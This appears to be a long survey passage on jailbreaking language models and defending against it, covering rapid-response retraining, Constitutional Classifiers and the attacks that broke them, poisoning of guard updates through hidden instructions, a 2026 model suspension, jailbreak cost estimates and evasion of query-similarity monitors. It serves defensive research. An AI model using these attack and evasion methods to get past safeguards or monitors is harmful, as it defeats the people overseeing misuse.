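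Retraining worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it lowered the average attack success rate across three chatbots by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if altered.

The text patterns also did well against unaltered attacks, cutting their success rate more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the patterns, with up to five tries for each jailbreak and variant to find one that matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. The result is an automatically written blocklist, with the usual weakness that a pattern for catching long runs of character codes won't match the same request in Morse code. The guard, a language model, could already recognise many harmful requests, so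 it probably learned more from the variants than their wording.

With no variants, attacks on the retrained guard succeeded about 12% of the time, counting both versions of each strategy. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The variants were uneven in quality. One was meant to be a request for a bomb but was instead a question about how to make an emergency warning device from household items, and the guard was trained on that harmless question as an example of a jailbreak.

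Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. This result is somewhat optimistic because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

More importantly, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained guard itself. The 93.6% was therefore measured on a static attack set, though a more demanding one than usual. Rapid response also lets the first attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate where a single answer could do great harm.

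### Constitutional Classifiers

Information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is the obvious example. Anthropic therefore trains classifiers for these subjects in advance, on attacks that language models generate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two versions.

They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable answers to a long series of questions. Suppose a process has ten steps and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry the failed steps, but may not know which answers are wrong.

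The constitution is a list of rules, in ordinary language, that says which content is allowed and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. Anthropic produces the training data from it in several stages:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
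2. Other programs translate, reword and disguise these texts, partly with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known techniques and invents further attacks.
4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text to keep false positives down.

When a new danger or technique appears, Anthropic can change the rules or the disguises and generate the data again.

One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still generating it.

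Anthropic first tested a prototype built to be as robust as possible. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

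None of the 113 reports achieved this. Nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a software bug kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points through length alone. The more basic problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for anyone to deploy it.

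The second version used smaller classifiers and many more examples of permitted content. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation than running the chatbot alone. In a test on chemical-weapons jailbreaks that used techniques left out of training, the chatbot blocked more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The test was automated and used a fixed set of attacks. The thousands of hours of human testing covered only the prototype.

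### Checking answers together with questions

Human testers later broke a system with the same design and acceptable refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and those four took testers an average of 27 hours each to find.

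The attackers exploited two weaknesses. Some scattered pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and asked the model to put them together, so the whole request never appeared in one place for the input classifier to detect. Others hid the answer from the output classifier with a code, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Glukhov and colleagues had foreseen the use of codes in 2023.

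These attacks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This does little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers. A two-stage cascade reduced the computation. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to a larger and more accurate one. Only the second stage can refuse, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user.

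The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies the chatbot's internal values by learned weights and sums the results. The chatbot has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

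Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is hard because each label describes a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentence, and only one may go on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's estimate is highest, so it can stay low during the opening and rise when the harmful part begins. They also average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

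When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines it too, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The combination did better than either part alone, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computation (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
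|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half of the full detail. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system silently on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

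The saving in computation is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. Even if it were no better than the first system, a result this good would occur by chance roughly one time in nine. Both probabilities assume that the attempts are independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests.

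Some attackers are stronger than bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Poisoning the updates

Each update also gives attackers some influence over the guard, because the guard trains on prompts derived from theirs. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) exploited this to attack rapid response, which they say Anthropic uses in its production safeguards. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the language model that writes variants of it. That model then produces the attacker's chosen text, which enters the training data labelled as a jailbreak.

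The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a more recent guard from Meta, on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless prompts. Each reported jailbreak produced about three variants, so 18 poisoned reports could corrupt up to 1% of the data.

With that 1%, an attacker could make the guard block almost any chosen kind of harmless prompt. It blocked 100% of multiple-choice questions after one attack and 98% of questions about professional law after another. Attacks on single subjects had little effect on other subjects, where the false positive rate averaged 4.7%. A company might not notice such a narrow fault.

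A second type of poisoning made the guard treat a chosen theme as a sign that a prompt was safe. In the worst case, it missed 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the theme. When the theme was Harry Potter, it missed 87% of plain harmful requests and 55% of PAIR jailbreaks with references to the books worked in. A guard retrained on clean data missed 6% of the same plain requests and none of the jailbreaks.

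The attacker in these experiments could not touch the harmless examples or change any labels. But three other conditions had to hold:

- The poisoned prompt still had to work as a jailbreak, or the company would not have collected it.
- The model that wrote the variants had to obey the hidden instructions. Huang and colleagues used Gemini, because GPT and Claude models refused to write jailbreak variants at all.
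- The new text had to reach the guard without anyone removing it.

The experiments used an open guard model and a small training set, so they don't show that the same number of reports would corrupt Anthropic's classifiers, which also train on data generated from a constitution.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, another language model screened each reported jailbreak before any variants were written from it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Removing the hidden instructions was harder than detecting them. Of the reports it caught, cleaning deleted the entire prompt in 35% and left traces of the attack in 56%.

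The second remedy was to have Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, write the variants. This cut the false positive rate on law questions from 98% to zero. However, the hidden instructions followed fixed, handwritten templates, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken the same model with an adaptive search. Huang and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to defeat this remedy too.

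A company can also test each retrained guard on harmless prompts before releasing it. That would expose a guard that blocks half of all traffic, but it could easily miss one that wrongly blocks prompts on a single subject the test set doesn't cover.

### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went offline worldwide because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

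On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under US export controls, citing national security. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

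According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing the bypass. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says that three other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It concludes that the technique exposed only routine defensive work.

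At the time of the suspension, Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The company had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security researcher, went further. She argued that the prompt had only asked the model to fix some code and was not a jailbreak, The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reported.

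The government's reasoning is less well documented. On 26 June it allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress". The blogger Simon Willison quoted a press report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might settle the dispute, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If that source was right, the dispute was only partly about the safeguards.

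The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government, and that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

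The 99% figure resembles the result for unaltered attacks in the rapid response benchmark. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique, though such a figure would better indicate how long the patch will last.

It is also unclear how much harm the patch prevents. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, a blocked user might get much the same answer from the weaker model.

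Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", Anthropic's term for the range of probably harmless requests it blocks in case some are harmful.

False positives are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to fix them. It does not want the model to find those that only a top expert could find. A request to check code for faults may look the same in both cases, so the classifier would have to estimate how hard the fault is to find.

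### Counting known jailbreaks

The Amazon technique wasn't the only one in circulation. 0DIN, a company with a commercial interest in jailbreak research, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many still worked:

| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
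| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 |

The suspension cut the test of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum and the last drop may look steeper than it was. The wider safety margin probably also explains some of that drop. Since these were all old jailbreaks, the count measures only how well Anthropic blocks known attacks.

Even so, it is surprising that any of the old jailbreaks worked on the first day. Anthropic could easily have tested those 11 before release, unless 0DIN had kept them to itself.

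Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, said he had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch by using several agents together. Anthropic disputed that his examples showed a real breach of its main safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that produces a rude joke and one that helps to shut down a power grid. Developers need a way to decide which to patch first, especially if each patch may increase the number of harmless requests blocked. Software companies have had a common scale for vulnerabilities, CVSS, for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what AI developers can learn from it.

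After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or tasks does the same technique work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
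- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unpatched ones.

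Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before it was known would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to rank patches, but it makes a jailbreak's rating depend on what other companies release. If a rival publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, every jailbreak of the guarded model loses most of its capability gain. Patching the guarded model would then prevent less harm, even though the model is no safer than before.

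By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything the technique in the Amazon report unlocked, so it would rank at or near the bottom of the scale. The government nevertheless treated it as grounds for export controls. A shared scale could have helped only if both sides had agreed on how much capability the technique added, which was what they disputed.

People who report jailbreaks have a similar complaint about developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and his co-authors write that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release. He and his co-authors found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A common severity scale would help outsiders dispute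 a developer's rating, but it would not oblige the developer to patch anything.

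## What a new attack costs compared with blocking it, 2024–2026

A developer who blocks one jailbreak gains little if an attacker can find the next for a few dollars. In July 2026, Adam Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak for four leading chatbots. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

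### The price of combining known techniques

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, for instance as the missing part of a document, while others claim a false authority or encode the text. They combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, had an experienced tester choose another 500, and narrowed them down in three stages:

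1. Try every combination on eight harmful requests per subject, and keep those that work on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the rest on all 72 requests for the subject. A combination that works on at least 75% of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Cost of finding one by random search |
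|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The first two prices are averages, calculated by dividing FAR.AI's spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable success. Their estimates are $102 to $206 per subject for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These exclude biology, where no combination was universal on any of the four models.

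Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they give different results for Grok's weakest subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of getting past Grok's defences on cyberattacks at $24, the lowest for any subject. Under the second method, the cost is $206, the highest for any subject on which Grok failed. The prices are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

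The $14,200 figure for each of the two stronger models is a calculated minimum cost, not an amount anyone spent. FAR.AI derived it from an upper limit on how often random combinations of techniques would work. For example, if 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. The minimum applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of techniques, and someone with a better idea might pay far less.

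FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the target's answers, because running such a search against each model would have been too expensive. It also assumed the attacker already has its software and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The automatic graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

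The researchers rewrote most of the techniques instead of copying published prompts because they expected companies to have patched their models against the exact wording. The rewritten versions often worked on Grok and Gemini.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, which Timm and colleagues attribute to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards. But FAR.AI's announcement points out that an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. If a weakly guarded model is capable enough to help, the cost of breaking its safeguards matters more than the cost of breaking those of the best-defended model.

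### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures an attack's difficulty by how much time its testers spend on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak.

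Much of that progress is confined to particular companies and subjects. Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. On a single model, it took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies called time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, and he said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improved.

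In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference. The institute's testers could also design an attack for that system, whereas FAR.AI's combinations were fixed in advance. A model can pass the cheaper test and still be jailbroken by an expert within a working day.

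The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

### Fixed disguises fail, adaptive search still works

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared both kinds of attack on three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from privacy to malware. The attacker was an openly available language model without safety training, working without human help. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five other models judged the answer harmful.

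| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

In the tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and rewrites those. Against Fable 5, it succeeded more than 100 times as often as the fixed disguises. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision. (The figures for repeated rewriting cover only about half of the requests, and Franco dropped that attack for Fable 5.1 because of its cost.)

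Training and filtering have evidently made the old disguises almost useless against these models. A 5% success rate is harder to interpret, because it is the share of requests that produced one harmful answer and does not imply a universal jailbreak. Most of Franco's topics also fall outside the weapons and cyber categories that developers guard most heavily, which helps explain why these results differ from FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5.

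Fable 5 resisted the tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it replied to fewer of the attempts, 56.1% compared with 91.0%. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. The separate safety classifiers that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 may account for some of the missing replies.

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust of the three, mainly because persuasion worked on it. Franco used a newer attacking model for that round, so part of the decline may be due to a stronger attacker.

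### An automated search for a few hundred dollars

In February 2026, AISI reported an automated search that had defeated two of the strongest safeguards in public use, both of which protect against biological misuse. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that the search needed no information about the safeguards except whether they had blocked each query.

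| Safeguard | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier, guarding GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

Both searches produced universal jailbreaks. By comparison, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful jailbreak, according to the UK AI Security Institute. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated attacks find.

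These prices exclude most of the work and access the first attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and they note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. They also used an existing human-made jailbreak to get past the chatbots' own refusals. Most importantly, they worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked queries would probably have led to a ban before the search was finished.

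The attack targeted the classifiers in use in November 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the system Anthropic described in January 2026 would also fail, or what breaking it would cost.

### AI agents as attackers

The need for months of expert labour is a barrier to attackers, but AI agents could lower it. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether an agent given the paper and the code could break published defences of image classifiers by itself. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but 13% of those from real research. With a stronger model, it broke 21% of the research defences. Research code is messy, and an agent has to understand it before it can find the flaw.

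Agents have become much better at programming since then, so those percentages probably understate what they can do now. The same skill also helps defenders, as it did the two-person team in the 2026 verification competition. But attacking is usually easier, because a broken defence is simple to recognise and no test can confirm that a defence will hold.

### When both sides use more computation

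Howe and colleagues studied the balance between attack and defence in 2024 and 2025, using language models of many sizes that they had trained to classify text. The attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, both with and without adversarial training. For every model they studied, the defender had to increase the computation for adversarial training by a larger factor than the attacker's increase to keep that rate constant.

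Size alone did not reliably make the models more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but each example took so much more computation that they used more overall to reach the same robustness. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think very large adversarially trained models might eventually favour the defender, though they are extrapolating from classifiers much smaller than today's chatbots.

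Data from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that waiting for more capable models won't solve the problem. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI warns that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the smaller model monitoring it cannot.

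### What one use of a jailbreak costs

The price of finding a jailbreak matters less than the price of each successful use. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a jailbreak costs $330 to find and people use it 1,000 times a day until the company blocks it. Then

cost per use = cost of the search / (uses per day × days until blocked).

| Time until the company blocks it | Uses | Cost per use |
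|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | $0.33 |
| One hour | 42 | About $8 |
| Ten minutes | 7 | About $47 |

Faster blocking raises the cost per use by a factor of more than 140. That would ruin a business selling thousands of jailbroken answers for a dollar each, but would hardly trouble someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon.

Several assumptions drive the result:

- **Volume.** With only 10 uses a day, each use already costs $33 if the block takes a day. A little-used jailbreak is also harder for the company to notice.
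- **Development.** If inventing the search cost $100,000, that adds $100 to each of the first 1,000 uses. Spread over 100 such jailbreaks, it adds $1.
- **Bans.** Suppose the company blocks half of the 660,000 queries and bans an account after 100 blocks. The attacker needs 3,300 accounts. At $1 each, they cost ten times as much as the search, and the ten-minute figure rises from $47 to about $519.
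- **Coverage of the patch.** If the attacker can alter the blocked jailbreak for $5 and get another ten minutes, each further use costs about 70 cents.

Under the last assumption, patching quickly loses most of its advantage unless the patch also covers variants of the jailbreak, which is the aim of rapid response.

Blocking also has drawbacks, mostly false positives, which recur for as long as a patch remains in place, while the attacker has to search for the attack only once. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and the patch wrongly blocks one in 100,000 of them, the service refuses 1,000 harmless requests every day.

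### Watching for the search itself

A classifier normally checks one conversation at a time, so it treats a search with 660,000 queries as 660,000 separate attempts. Davies and colleagues recommend that companies also monitor queries in batches. The failed attempts are conspicuous in a batch, even though the finished jailbreak may get past the classifier.

The simplest response is to ban accounts that trigger too many blocks. This works best when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the provider checks identities or payment cards. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and a strict limit will also catch biologists and security researchers whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier.

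The company can instead look for similar queries, whichever accounts they come from. Li and colleagues built a system called Blacklight for image classifiers in 2022. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers usually has to submit one picture many times with slight changes, and Blacklight detects the repetition:

1. Round the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Cut the image into overlapping runs of pixels and compute a hash of each run, a short code that changes completely if the run changes.
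3. Keep a small selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the image if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with that of an earlier query.

Blacklight detected all eight attacks that Li and colleagues tested, often after a few queries. Switching to new accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the system compares images regardless of which account sent them.

But none of the eight attacks had to avoid such a detector. In 2023, Feng and colleagues adapted existing attacks to evade Blacklight and similar systems. Their attacker first learned how similar two queries could be before the system rejected one, then kept later queries just different enough to be accepted, while still learning from the answers. Success rates rose from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

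Similarity between prompts is also a weak sign of an attack, since a shop that generates product descriptions from a template may send thousands of nearly identical prompts. But a chatbot company has more evidence than Blacklight did, because it can also see which prompts were blocked. Very few honest customers send long runs of similar prompts that a bioweapons classifier keeps blocking. To escape detection, an attacker would have to avoid blocks as well as repetition, but the search that AISI used learns from being blocked.

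Nobody has published a test of how much such monitoring would raise the $330 price. The monitoring also can't detect attempts made on a private copy of an open model. If a jailbreak developed there also works on the company's system, the attacker may need to send that system only a few queries.

### Once the weights are public

All of these measures depend on the company running the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without the separate classifiers, and there are no accounts to ban or queries to monitor. The company also can't patch copies already downloaded. In the illustration, the attack would then never be blocked, so its cost per use would fall towards zero.

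An attacker may not need to jailbreak a closed model if an open one has the same capability. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals. It put the best open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on a closed model may only delay access to a dangerous capability. The institute thinks the delay is still valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

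Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, might still work as a defence after publication. The institute describes early evidence that this can prevent some harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precisely the method works in practice.
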